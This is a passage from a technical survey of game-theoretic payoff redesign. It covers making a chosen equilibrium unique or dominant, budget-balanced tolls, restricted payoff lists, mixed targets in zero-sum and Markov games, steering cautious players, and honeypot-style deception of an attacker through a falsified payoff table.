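The method can leave equilibria other than the target, in either mixed or pure strategies. Other pure equilibria are possible because the program checks only the cells on the designer's list. Suppose it removes (S3, S3) by making the row player prefer S4 when the column player plays S3. If S3 is the column player's best reply to S4, this creates a new equilibrium at (S4, S3). The designer can add that cell to the list and run the program again, or list every cell except the target from the start.

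In a two-by-two table, the designer can make a strict target equilibrium unique by removing any other pure equilibrium. Only the cell diagonally opposite the target can be one. For both players to randomise, each must prefer the target action when the opponent plays their target action, and the other action when the opponent plays their other action. The opposite cell would then also be an equilibrium, so removing that equilibrium rules out mixed equilibria too. The new Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift tables therefore each have a unique equilibrium.

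With three actions each, this no longer holds:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (C, C). A designer with that target could list all eight other cells as unwanted, and the program would leave the table unchanged. But the game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A or B with probability 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is then 2, and a player who switches to C gets 0. Both players prefer this equilibrium to the target. Eshoa and Zomorrodi acknowledge that their framework covers only pure equilibria.

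One remedy is to make C dominant for the row player. This requires a total payoff change of 6 in the limit, since C falls short by 3 against both A and B. The column player will then choose C too.

### Tolls and subsidies that balance

A designer can make the chosen actions dominant without spending any money, even if the players make mistakes. In *Fair, Individually Rational and Cheap Adjustment*, Polevoy and Dziubiński consider a planner who charges tolls to some players and pays subsidies to others, where total tolls always equal total subsidies. One example is a city that wants each family to choose the nearest school but has no money to reward families and no legal power to force them.

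Their method makes any chosen pair of actions strictly dominant in a finite game. They also require that a player who follows the plan never pays a toll and never receives less than the other player does. At the target both players follow the plan, so neither can pay, and since the payments add up to zero, neither receives anything. In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives 3 and a lone defector gets 5, it is enough for a lone defector to pay the cooperator slightly more than 2. With a payment of 2.1 the table becomes:

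| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.1, 2.9 |
| **Row defects** | 2.9, 2.1 | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is now strictly dominant for both players. The same payment punishes the defector and compensates the cooperator, so it closes two shortfalls.

Measured by the L1 norm, the change comes to 8 in the limit, compared with 6 for the smallest change that makes cooperation dominant. Polevoy and Dziubiński prove that their method minimises total transfers among adjustments that meet their conditions, and a planner without a budget will probably care more about those conditions than about the extra 2. However, the planner must be able to collect the tolls, while an outsider who only promises rewards does not need to collect anything.

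### Payoffs from a fixed list

So far the designer could choose any number as a payoff, but many real payoffs come from a short list. A teacher gives grades, a tournament awards a win, a draw or a loss, and an employer may pay only whole amounts per hour. Han and colleagues look for the table closest to the original that uses only payoffs from such a list and makes the target the unique equilibrium. They add that an attacker who tampers with payoffs may also have to stay within the list, because unusual values are easy to notice.

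A two-player zero-sum game needs at least three permitted values. If the target is a strict equilibrium, the row player's payoffs must satisfy

payoff if only the row player deviates < payoff at the target < payoff if only the column player deviates.

Three values are also always enough. The designer puts the middle value in the target cell, the lowest in the rest of its column and the highest in the rest of its row. The other cells can contain anything.

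If the only possible payoffs are a win, a draw and a loss, the target therefore has to be a draw. Suppose the designer wants both players of rock-paper-scissors to choose rock. Two rocks already draw and rock already beats scissors, so the designer only has to make rock beat paper. With 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, this changes two entries of the matrix by 2 each, a total change of 4. If any number were allowed, rock would only need to do slightly better than a draw against paper, and the total change would be just over 2.

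When the game doesn't have to be zero-sum, each player has a separate payoff in each cell, and two payoff values are enough to make the target strictly dominant. For example, a teacher who can only pass or fail students could pass everyone who plays their part in the target and fail everyone who doesn't. At least two are necessary, because a player who gets the same payoff from every action has no reason to choose their part in the target.

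A fixed list also removes the need to choose a margin, because a strictly better payoff must be at least one level higher. The number of possible tables is finite, so one of them must require the smallest change. Han and colleagues present this as an advantage over linear programs, which reach only an approximate optimum. The advantage is modest, since the designer of a linear program can make the approximation as close as they like. The list itself has a larger effect on how much the payoffs must change, as rock-paper-scissors shows.

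### Finding the nearest permitted table

Trying every table is impractical even for small games. A zero-sum game with six actions per player and ten permitted values per entry has 10³⁶ possible tables. Han and colleagues avoid this search by observing that once the designer fixes the payoff in the target cell, the best choice for every other entry follows immediately.

For a zero-sum game and a given target, their algorithm works as follows:

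1. Round every entry outside the target's row and column to the nearest permitted value. These entries don't affect whether the target is a strict equilibrium.
2. Try each permitted value in the target cell.
3. Round the other entries in the target's column. If a rounded entry is not below the value in the target cell, replace it with the next permitted value below that one.
4. Round the other entries in the target's row. If a rounded entry is not above the value in the target cell, replace it with the next permitted value above that one.
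5. Add up the absolute changes and keep the value that gives the lowest total.

The adjacent level is the best replacement in steps 3 and 4 because moving further from the original payoff can only increase the cost.

In Han and colleagues' example, the permitted values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, the target is the upper left cell, and the original matrix is:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 | 2 |
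| **Down** | 0 | 0 |

The target is already an equilibrium, but not a strict one, because the row player gets 0 from either row if the column player chooses left. The lower right entry is free and stays at 0. The algorithm then compares the four possible values for the target cell:

| Value tried at the target | Lower left entry | Upper right entry | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Would have to be below −1 | 2 | Impossible |
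| 0 | Falls from 0 to −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | Would have to be above 2 | Impossible |

The designer can make the smallest change, which is 1 in the L1 norm, either by raising the payoff at the target to 1 or by lowering the payoff below it to −1. If the designer raises the target payoff, the row player wins 1 from the column player in every game. If the designer lowers the other payoff, neither player wins anything, so a designer who cares about fairness would choose this option. The change has to be this large only because payoffs must come from the list. If any number were allowed, an arbitrarily small change would break the tie between the two payoffs.

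The target cell needs this search because raising its payoff makes the target more attractive to the row player and less attractive to the column player. In a game that isn't zero-sum, this conflict disappears, and the problem splits into many small ones, one for each player and each combination of the opponents' actions. In each, the algorithm tries every permitted payoff for the target action and lowers the payoffs of rival actions where necessary. No payoff appears in more than one of these problems, so solving each separately makes the target dominant with the least total change to the table.

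In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example with whole-number payoffs from 0 to 5, cooperation must be better than defection by at least 1. Each player's shortfalls are therefore 3 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector, so making cooperation dominant for both players requires a total payoff change of 10. Making mutual cooperation the unique equilibrium requires a total change of only 8, because only one player must also prefer to cooperate against a defector. With unrestricted payoffs, the two totals were 6 and 5 in the limit.

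### Running times and experiments

Han and colleagues save time by trying the values for the target cell from highest to lowest, instead of rebuilding the table for each value as a simpler version of the algorithm would. Suppose the permitted values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the value at the target has just fallen from 8 to 7. Every entry that the algorithm had already lowered to 7 must now fall to 6. Since all these entries move by the same amount, the algorithm multiplies that amount by the number of entries instead of recalculating each cost.

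For a zero-sum game with N cells and m permitted values, the time for one target is at most proportional to (m + N) log m. A designer who has not chosen a target can repeat the calculation for all N cells and pick the one whose value to them, minus the cost, is highest. The algorithm for general games also takes little more time than reading the table when the list of permitted values is short. But the table grows exponentially with the number of players, so any method that reads every payoff becomes slow when there are many players.

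Han and colleagues tested the zero-sum algorithm on games with six actions per player and ten permitted values, drawing the original payoffs, the permitted values and the target at random. In every trial the target was the only equilibrium, pure or mixed, and the cost matched the one found by a separate integer program to within 10⁻⁷. In further tests the running time grew linearly with the number of cells and logarithmically with the number of permitted values, as the theory predicts, except that very long lists of permitted values took proportionally more time.

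These experiments mainly confirm that the code works, since the theorems already guarantee the result. Random payoffs also make the changes look larger than the target requires. In a six-by-six game, 25 of the 36 cells have nothing to do with the target, but any original payoff in them that isn't on the list of valid payoffs still has to change. A designer who starts from a table of valid grades or wages avoids these extra changes.

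## Making a mixed strategy the only equilibrium of a zero-sum game

Rewriting a payoff table for one chosen pair of actions makes the players do the same thing every time. A designer may instead want them to vary their actions. For example, traffic should spread over all the available roads, and a board game is more entertaining if good players don't always make the same move. Wu and colleagues, who study this problem in two-player zero-sum games, add that someone who secretly alters a game may prefer a mixed equilibrium because a pure one looks suspicious. This is plausible for large games because their pure equilibria are rare. A random game with n actions that treats both players alike has a pure equilibrium with probability n/2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 2% for ten actions, by a formula in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016).

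The designer may also care about the value of the game, which is what the row player wins on average. A value of 0 makes the game fair, but an attacker may want a value that favours one side.

A mixed strategy can't be dominant, because its payoff is a weighted average of its actions' payoffs and so can't beat all of them. The designer can therefore at most make the target the unique equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, cautious players will then also play the target, because its strategies are the only security strategies.

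### A test for uniqueness

Write R for the row player's payoff matrix, p and q for the target strategies of the row and column players, and v for the value. An action is in use if the target gives it a positive probability. Wu and colleagues prove that the target is the unique equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

- **Equal payoffs in use.** Each of the row player's actions in use earns v against q, and each of the column player's actions in use gives the row player v against p.
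- **Strictly worse outside.** Each unused row earns less than v against q, and each unused column gives the row player more than v against p.
- **Invertibility.** The bordered matrix M = [B, −1; 1ᵀ, 0] is invertible. Here B contains the payoffs for the actions in use, with a column of −1s added on the right, a row of 1s below and a 0 in the corner.

The conditions on payoffs make the target an equilibrium, and the invertibility of M rules out other ways of mixing the same actions. When both players use two actions, with payoffs a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant of M is a + d − b − c. If each player's two actions have equal expected payoffs, this determinant is zero only when all four entries of B are the same, in which case the players' choices don't affect their payoffs.

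With three actions, uniqueness can fail in a less obvious way. Suppose the players of Matching Pennies may also pass, in which case nobody wins anything:

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Tails** | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Pass** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing each action with probability 1/3 is an equilibrium, since every action then earns 0. But the players are also in equilibrium if they pass with any other probability, as long as they show heads and tails equally often. The matrix M is singular because its heads column plus its tails column equals twice its pass column. Brandl notes that a zero-sum game has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, since any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

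To see why the three conditions are enough, suppose the column player has another equilibrium strategy s. Equilibrium strategies are interchangeable in a zero-sum game, so p and s also form an equilibrium with value v. Then s uses no action that q leaves unused, because each of those gives the row player more than v against p. None of the row player's actions earns more than v against s, so if an action used in p earned less, p would earn less than v on average. Every action used in p therefore earns exactly v against s, and the probabilities in s add up to 1. These are linear equations with matrix M, so if M is invertible, their only solution is q. The same argument applies to the row player.

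Conversely, if M is square but singular, the column player can shift probability between actions in use without changing what the row player's actions in use earn. In the game with passing, the shift moves probability from passing equally to heads and tails. A small enough shift gives a second equilibrium, because unused rows still earn less than v. The strict gap is also necessary. Brandl proves that a game has several equilibria if an unused action ties with those in use.

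The border is needed even when the players use every action. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) gives a similar test for invertible payoff matrices. Rock-paper-scissors has a unique equilibrium and an invertible bordered matrix, but its payoff matrix has determinant zero, so this test does not cover it.

### Which targets are possible

M is invertible only if it is square, so both players must use the same number of actions. If the column player used more actions than the row player, there would be more unknown probabilities than equations.

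The value must also lie strictly inside the limits on payoffs. Suppose every payoff must be between −b and b, and the designer wants a value of b. The row player can average b only if every payoff in B equals b. If the players mix over two or more actions, a constant B leaves them free to mix in any way. If each uses a single action, any other column would have to give the row player more than b, which the limit forbids. The argument for −b is the same. (The published proof relies on unused actions, so a target that uses every action needs the separate argument about a constant B.)

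Wu and colleagues prove that these two requirements are also sufficient, by constructing a suitable game for any target that meets them. They call it extended rock-paper-scissors. Number the k actions in use from 0 to k − 1 and count in a circle, so that action 0 follows action k − 1. The row player's action i then

- loses c/(pᵢqᵢ₊₁) to the column player's action i + 1,
- wins c/(pᵢqᵢ₊₂) against action i + 2, and
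- draws against the other actions in use.

The constant c is the smallest product in these denominators, which keeps every payoff between −1 and 1. A player who chooses an unused action against an action in use loses 1, and if both players choose unused actions, the payoff is 0. For k = 1, the target is a pure equilibrium with payoff 0.

Suppose the designer wants both players to choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The construction gives:

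| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Paper** | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The players choose rock more often because less is at stake when they do. Against the target mix, each action's expected win and expected loss cancel out, so every action earns 0. No other mix makes every action earn 0. If the column player uses probabilities s instead of q, action i earns 0 only if sᵢ₊₁/qᵢ₊₁ = sᵢ₊₂/qᵢ₊₂. Applying this condition to every action shows that all the ratios are equal, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, s must equal q.

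Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number and then adding v keeps the same unique equilibrium and makes the value of the game v. A small enough multiplier brings the payoffs as close to v as needed, so v can be any number strictly between −b and b.

### Relax and Perturb

The extended game proves that a solution exists, but it may be very different from the original game. The designer can search for a closer one. Because p and q are fixed, expected payoffs are linear in the unknown entries of R, and so are the conditions on equal payoffs and strict gaps. If the designer fixed only which actions are used, and not their probabilities, the constraints would contain products of unknowns. Wu and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

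Invertibility is harder to impose. Rock-paper-scissors and its reverse, in which every win becomes a loss, both have equal probabilities as their unique equilibrium. But averaging the two tables gives a game in which every payoff is 0, so the acceptable tables don't form a convex set, and standard methods of convex optimisation don't apply. The Relax and Perturb algorithm therefore drops this condition at first and restores it afterwards:

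1. Find the cheapest table in which the actions in use earn v, unused actions are worse by at least a margin ι, the value is in the desired range, and every payoff is between −b + λ and b − λ.
2. Draw a random number ε between −λ and λ.
3. Add ε times the extended rock-paper-scissors table for the target.

The search in step 1 is a linear program if the cost is the L1 norm of the payoff changes and a quadratic program if it is the sum of their squares. Both are quick to solve. The target remains an equilibrium after the random addition because every action in use earns 0 on average in the extended game. Step 1 left a margin of λ at each end of the allowed payoff range, so the addition keeps the payoffs within their limits.

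The determinant of M is a polynomial in ε of degree k − 1, whose leading coefficient is the nonzero determinant for the extended game. So M is singular for at most k − 1 values of ε, and a random draw avoids them with probability 1. *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (Viossat, 2009) notes that almost all zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium, so ordinary random noise would also tend to produce one. But the noise would shift the equilibrium probabilities away from the target.

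In Matching Pennies with passing, the original table already passes step 1, so the relaxed program changes nothing. Adding 0.01 times rock-paper-scissors gives:

| | Heads | Tails | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 | −1.01 | 0.01 |
| **Tails** | −0.99 | 1 | −0.01 |
| **Pass** | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

Choosing each action with probability 1/3 is now the only equilibrium. The total change is 0.06, and the designer can make it as small as they like but not zero. (If payoffs had to stay between −1 and 1, step 1 would first have had to shrink the original stakes slightly, to make room for the −1.01.)

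In general, the algorithm's cost approaches the lower limit as ι and λ go to zero. For piecewise linear costs such as the L1 norm, Wu and colleagues prove that the algorithm's cost exceeds this limit by at most a constant times the larger of ι and λ.

Their guarantee needs a correction when some actions are unused. A negative ε makes unused actions more attractive by |ε|, so it can eliminate the gap ι if λ is larger than ι. Drawing only positive values of ε fixes this, because they widen the gap.

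### Two companies that share a spring

Wu and colleagues illustrate the designer's problem with two firms, SpringRow and SpringCol, that bottle water from the same spring. Each can pollute it or take care not to. SpringRow has a filter that copes if one firm pollutes but not if both do, whereas SpringCol has no filter. If exactly one firm pollutes, SpringRow's water is therefore the only satisfactory product and it takes the whole market. Otherwise the firms are equally good or equally bad and share the market. SpringRow's advantage is:

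| | SpringCol pollutes | SpringCol is clean |
|---|---|---|
| **SpringRow pollutes** | 0 | 1 |
| **SpringRow is clean** | 1 | 0 |

In the unique equilibrium, each firm pollutes half the time. SpringRow pollutes to ruin its rival's product, and SpringCol pollutes to overwhelm the filter. The game's value is 0.5, so SpringRow has three quarters of the market on average.

The government wants neither firm to pollute. This target is pure, so M has determinant 1 and no perturbation is needed. SpringCol already loses the market if it pollutes alone, so the government only has to deter SpringRow. With a margin of 0.01, SpringRow's payoff for polluting alone must fall from 1 to −0.01, a change of 1.01. Fining whichever firm pollutes and giving the money to the other would also work, but it would change two payoffs by 1.01 each, for a total of 2.02.

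As with the fines in the Prisoner's Dilemma, no money changes hands once both firms stay clean.

### Redesigned games

A mixed target rarely allows such savings, because the players reach every combination of the actions in use some of the time. In simplified two-finger Morra, each player shows one or two fingers. The row player wins the total if it is even and loses it if it is odd:

| | One finger | Two fingers |
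|---|---|---|
| **One finger** | 2 | −3 |
| **Two fingers** | −3 | 4 |

In equilibrium, each player shows one finger with probability 7/12, and the row player loses an average of 1/12 per round. Wu and colleagues make the game fair without changing the equilibrium by raising the payoff of 2 to 2.04 and each payoff of −3 to −2.86. The total change is about 0.327, slightly less than the 0.333 needed to add 1/12 to every payoff.

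If each change is weighted by how often the players reach it, both redesigns change the payoffs by an average of 1/12 per round. No fair redesign with this equilibrium can change them by less, because the average change must make up the row player's average loss.

Another of their examples adds fire and water to rock-paper-scissors. Fire beats the three original actions, those three beat water, and water beats fire. The equilibrium gives fire and water a probability of 1/3 each and the other three 1/9 each, which people may find hard to work out. Tripling the stakes when fire meets water makes all five actions equally likely, for a total change of 4. Switching to rock-paper-scissors-Spock-lizard, a known game with the same simple equilibrium, would take a change of 8.

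The classic version of Morra has four actions, because players also guess how many fingers the other will show. It is fair but has infinitely many equilibria. Wu and colleagues find a game with equal probabilities as its equilibrium for a total change of 4, but the row player now loses 0.25 per round. They had not restricted the value. A designer who required a value of 0 could have had a fair game for the same total change, for example with these four adjustments:

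| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 2 → 3 | −3 | 0 |
| **B** | −2 | 0 | 0 → −1 | 3 |
| **C** | 3 | 0 | 0 | −4 → −3 |
| **D** | 0 → −1 | −3 | 4 | 0 |

Every row and column now adds up to 0, and equal probabilities are the only equilibrium. The new game is fair on average but no longer symmetric, which is unavoidable with four actions in use. In a symmetric zero-sum game, exchanging the rows and columns of M reverses the sign of every entry. A matrix with this property is singular if it has an odd number of rows, so the number of actions in use must be odd, as Brandl also shows.

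The method scales well to large games. On a laptop, Wu and colleagues solved random games with 512 actions per player (262,144 payoffs) in roughly ten seconds. In a four-by-four game, the size of the change to the payoffs had levelled off by the time both margins had shrunk to 0.0001.

### Games that move between states

In a Markov game, each state has its own payoff table, and the players' actions determine the probability of each next state. Wu and colleagues consider a zero-sum Markov game that lasts H periods, in which the designer can change the payoffs but not these probabilities.

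A player in a Markov game cares about the immediate payoff and about what the next state is worth. Write R_h(s) for the payoff table in period h and state s, P_h(s′|s) for the table of probabilities of moving to state s′, and v_h(s) for the value of being in state s in period h. The players then act on the table

Q_h(s) = R_h(s) + sum over s′ of P_h(s′|s) v_{h+1}(s′).

In the last period there is no next state, so Q equals R. A Markov perfect equilibrium consists of strategies that form a Nash equilibrium of Q in every state and period, including states that the players never reach. It is unique exactly when Q has a unique Nash equilibrium in every state and period.

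The designer can therefore apply the same three conditions to Q instead of R. Finding the value of a state normally requires solving a game, but the designer has already specified how the players will act, so the values become ordinary variables. The equation for Q is then linear, and the search is still a linear program under the L1 norm. Afterwards, the algorithm perturbs the payoffs in each state separately. Because the extended game has value 0, this doesn't change the value of any state, so the equations for earlier periods still hold.

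A target can be made the only equilibrium exactly when both players use the same number of actions in each state and period, and the desired range of values includes a number strictly between −Hb and Hb. To prove that such a value v is achievable, Wu and colleagues use a scaled-down extended game in every state and add v/H to each payoff. All states in a given period are then worth the same, so the players can treat each period as a separate game.

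If the designer has no preference about the overall value, Wu and colleagues suggest solving a separate small program for each state, working backwards from the last period. This is convenient but can change payoffs more than necessary. Suppose two of the row player's undesired actions lead to the same later state, and each yields 1 more than the target action. Lowering the target payoff in that state by 1 may fix both problems for a total change of 1. But if the later state already has the right equilibrium, the backward method leaves it unchanged. If raising the target action's payoff would also tempt the column player to deviate, the method then needs a change of 2 in the earlier period. Solving for all states together finds the smaller change.

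### Beyond two-player zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, the designer can rule out every other equilibrium by checking only the target, but this doesn't work in general games. In *On Some Saddle Point Matrices and Applications to Completely Mixed Equilibrium*, Milchtaich and Ostrowski use bordered matrices of both players' payoffs to test whether a two-player game has exactly one equilibrium in which both players use every action. A game can pass this test and still have equilibria that use fewer actions. For example, the Prisoner's Dilemma altered into a coordination game passes but also has two pure equilibria.

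Two-by-two games are small enough to check by hand. Suppose the designer wants both players of the original Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate exactly half the time. Raising one payoff for each player by 3 is enough:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player now wants to do the opposite of the column player, while the column player wants to match the row player. No pair of pure actions satisfies both, and each player is indifferent only if the other cooperates with probability 1/2. The total change is 6, the same as the change needed to make cooperation dominant for both players. No smaller change works, because defection's advantages of 2 and 1 must cancel out for each player.

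For larger general games, designers know which targets are possible (both players must again use equally many actions) but have no efficient method for finding the cheapest change. *Constructing bimatrix games with unique equilibrium points* (1988) describes a wide class of games that have any such target as their unique equilibrium, with any payoffs for the two players. To choose the cheapest of all suitable games, a designer needs a test that covers every possible equilibrium. Conitzer and Sandholm prove in *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002) that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player game has an equilibrium with certain natural properties, and that counting equilibria is also hard. A designer could avoid this by considering only games that are easy to check, such as zero-sum ones, but might then miss the cheapest solution.

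Small errors in the payoffs matter less. If a two-player game has a unique equilibrium, so does every game with sufficiently similar payoffs, according to a 1981 result of Jansen's that Viossat cites. The equilibrium probabilities may shift a little, so players who estimate their payoffs from data, corrupted or not, may slightly miss a mixed target. Mixed targets also require exact ties, so a short list of permitted payoffs suits them less well than the pure targets of Han and colleagues.

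With three players, an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can make a unique equilibrium no longer unique. In Viossat's example, one player is indifferent between two actions at the equilibrium, but a second player would react to any change in the first player's behaviour. Slightly lowering the second player's payoff from reacting, by however little, stops that player from responding to small deviations, which creates infinitely many equilibria.

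Other many-player games don't have this weakness. *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* (2026) describes a game in which players are arranged in a circle and each has two actions. Each player wants to match the next one, except the last, who wants to differ from the first. In the only equilibrium, every player plays each action with probability 1/2, and after small payoff changes the game still has a unique equilibrium, which is mixed and close to the original. More generally, *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* (2025) credits Kreps with proving in 1981 that any combination of fully mixed strategies is the unique equilibrium of some game in which each player has two actions.

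Zero-sum structure can be an obstacle to uniqueness when there are more than two players. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) studies games in which every pair of players interacts and each player chooses a list of unrestricted real numbers instead of probabilities. Zero-sum games of this kind can have a unique equilibrium only if the players' lists contain an even number of entries in total, for the same algebraic reason that symmetric two-player games need an odd number of actions in use. Uniqueness may matter less if the players learn by continuously adjusting their choices in the direction that raises their payoffs. Bailey proves that their average choices then converge to the equilibrium closest to where they started, so a designer who can set the starting point could select an equilibrium without changing any payoffs.

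## One player changes the payoffs its opponent acts on

A cautious player will choose the target only if it is their security strategy, so making it an equilibrium may have no effect on them. Steering such a player can require smaller payoff changes than steering one who looks for an equilibrium. But a cautious player relies entirely on the payoff table, so an opponent who can falsify the table can exploit them.

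### Making the target the cautious choice

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma, the row player gets 3 or 0 from cooperating and 5 or 1 from defecting. Both actions do worst against an opponent who defects, and cooperating then gives 1 less than defecting. If the designer raises the payoff for cooperating alone from 0 to just over 1, cooperation guarantees slightly more than 1. Any strategy that sometimes defects gets less than that against a defector, so cooperation is now the security strategy. The L1 norm of this change is just over 1. The designer can instead raise the payoff for cooperating alone to just over 0.5 and lower the payoff for mutual defection to just under 0.5, which reduces the max norm to just over 0.5.

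No smaller change works, because defection remains strictly dominant, and therefore the security strategy, until cooperation at least ties with it against one of the opponent's actions. Cooperation pays 2 less than defection against one action and 1 less against the other, so the smallest change that produces a tie is 1 in the L1 norm or 0.5 in the max norm. Making cooperation dominant takes a change of 3 in the L1 norm or 1 in the max norm.

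With a margin of 0.1 and the same change for both players, the table becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1.1, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Two cautious players now cooperate and get 3 each. The total change is just over 2 in the limit, about half of the 4 needed to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Because mutual cooperation still isn't an equilibrium, the designer depends on the players staying cautious. A player who notices that the other always cooperates has a good reason to stop cooperating.

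Caution can also increase the payoff change needed to steer a player. If cooperating against a defector gave −5 instead of 0, a cautious player would need a change of 6, while a change of 2 would still be enough to make cooperation a best response to a cooperator.

A pure action is a security strategy exactly when it is a best response to some belief that the opponent will choose only among the replies that minimize the player's payoff from that action. This follows from the minimax theorem, applied to an imaginary zero-sum game in which the opponent tries only to minimize the player's payoff. The designer can therefore use the methods for zero-sum games on the player's own matrix, even if the real game is not zero-sum, but must also search over the imaginary opponent's strategy, which is not given in advance.

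### Amounts that depend only on the opponent's action

If the designer adds an amount w_j to all of a player's payoffs against the opponent's action j, the player's best responses stay the same, as they did with the extra 100 for facing a cooperator in the earlier example, so the game's equilibria don't change either. But the payments can change the player's security strategy, which a cautious player chooses by comparing the worst cases of different strategies, because those worst cases may occur against different opposing actions.

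The coordination version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the designer had cut the payoff for defecting alone to 2, shows how. Mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, but a cautious player still defected. Now the designer also promises the row player 3 whenever the column player defects:

| Row player's payoffs | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 | 0 → 3 |
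| **Row defects** | 2 | 1 → 4 |

Cooperation guarantees 3, and any strategy that sometimes defects gets less than 3 against a cooperator, so a cautious row player cooperates. If the designer makes the same promise to the column player, both cooperate and the designer pays nothing. This is a large change to the table, with an L1 norm of 6 for each player, when raising the single payoff of 0 to just over 1 would have been enough. But players who best respond behave exactly as before, so a designer can steer the cautious ones separately.

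The same trick works for any action that is a best response to some belief about what the opponent will do. The amounts can be set so that the action yields the same payoff, c, whatever the opponent does. Under that belief, every other strategy yields at most c on average, so none can guarantee more than c. The action itself guarantees c, so it is a security strategy. The trick doesn't work for cooperation in the original Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation is not a best response to any belief.

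Hargreaves Heap and Seven use changes of this kind to compare caution with equilibrium play. They prove that for any equilibrium of a two-player game, there is another game with the same best responses and the same payoffs at that equilibrium, in which every security strategy guarantees the player at least the equilibrium payoff and at least one security strategy is pure. To see why, let c be the player's equilibrium payoff and let a be an action the player uses in the equilibrium. For each opponent action, the change adds the same amount to all the player's payoffs, chosen so that a pays exactly c. Since a already earns c on average against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, the added amounts average zero there and leave the equilibrium payoff unchanged.

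A game of Harsanyi's that they discuss can serve as an example. The row player's payoffs are 3 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. In the only equilibrium the column player chooses each column half the time, and the row player expects 1.5. A cautious row player chooses the top row with probability 1/4, which also guarantees 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 in the left column and adding 1.5 in the right one gives:

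| Row player's payoffs | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 → 1.5 | 0 → 1.5 |
| **Bottom** | 1 → −0.5 | 2 → 3.5 |

The equilibrium and its payoffs are the same as before, but the cautious player now always chooses the top row.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven also work out when such changes can make two cautious players both strictly better off than in the chosen equilibrium, without altering the equilibrium's payoffs. This is possible whenever both players have at least three actions and neither plays a pure strategy in the equilibrium. How well cautious play does compared with equilibrium play therefore depends partly on payoffs that a player choosing a best response can ignore.

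### Lying about the payoffs

The payoff changes so far have been real. In cybersecurity, defenders often change only what an attacker believes, for example by setting up a honeypot, a fake server that looks worth attacking. *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (Gould and Vamvoudakis, 2025) studies a general version of this idea. The row player, the deceiver, knows the true matrix G, whose entries are what it pays the column player, and announces a false matrix G′ = G + D. The column player, the victim, sees only G′ and plays a security strategy for it, but the payments still follow G.

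The lie must be plausible, so the induced 1-norm of D, its largest column sum of absolute values, can be at most Δ. Each column corresponds to one of the victim's actions, so for each action, the deceiver's misstatements of its payoffs can add up to at most Δ in absolute value.

Take an attacker who can attack server A or server B, and a defender who can guard only one of them. An attack on the unguarded server is worth 4 and an attack on the guarded one is worth nothing. In equilibrium both players choose each server half the time, and the defender loses 2 on average. With a budget of 1, the defender can pretend that the attacker gets 1 more whenever the guard is at A:

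| Attacker's payoff | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard A** | 0 → 1 | 4 → 5 |
| **Guard B** | 4 | 0 |

The attacker's security strategy for the false table is to attack A with probability 5/8, which seems to guarantee a payoff of 2.5. The defender always guards A and loses only 4 × 3/8 = 1.5. With a budget of 4, the same kind of lie makes the attacker attack A every time, and the defender loses nothing.

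This lie adds an amount to the attacker's payoffs that depends only on what the defender does, so it leaves the attacker's best responses unchanged. An attacker who had watched the defender guard A every day would attack B whether or not they believed the table. The lie works only because the attacker plays cautiously instead of responding to the defender's behaviour.

### Finding the best lie

The deceiver's problem has two levels, because the victim solves a problem of their own after hearing the announcement:

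minimise xᵀGy over x, D and y,

where y is a security strategy for G + D and ‖D‖₁ ≤ Δ.

Gould and Vamvoudakis turn this into a single program with the help of the minimax theorem. They add a number v and a second row strategy ω, and require that

(G + D)y ≥ v and (G + D)ᵀω ≤ v

in every entry. The first condition means that y guarantees the victim at least v in the announced game. The second means that a row player using ω could hold the victim to at most v. Both can be true only if v is the value of the announced game and y is a security strategy for it.

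The program is exact but hard to solve because the unknown lie D is multiplied by the unknown strategies y and ω. Solvers split the problem into more and more cases, and in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Their faster method removes the products in three steps:

1. The deceiver can always choose a pure action as a best reply to y, so the method solves a separate problem for each row and keeps the best result.
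2. It considers only lies whose columns are all equal to some vector d. Then Dy = d whatever y is, and the budget becomes a limit of Δ on the sum of the absolute entries of d.
3. It requires that Gy + d ≥ v for a fixed v, and uses binary search to find the highest v for which this is possible.

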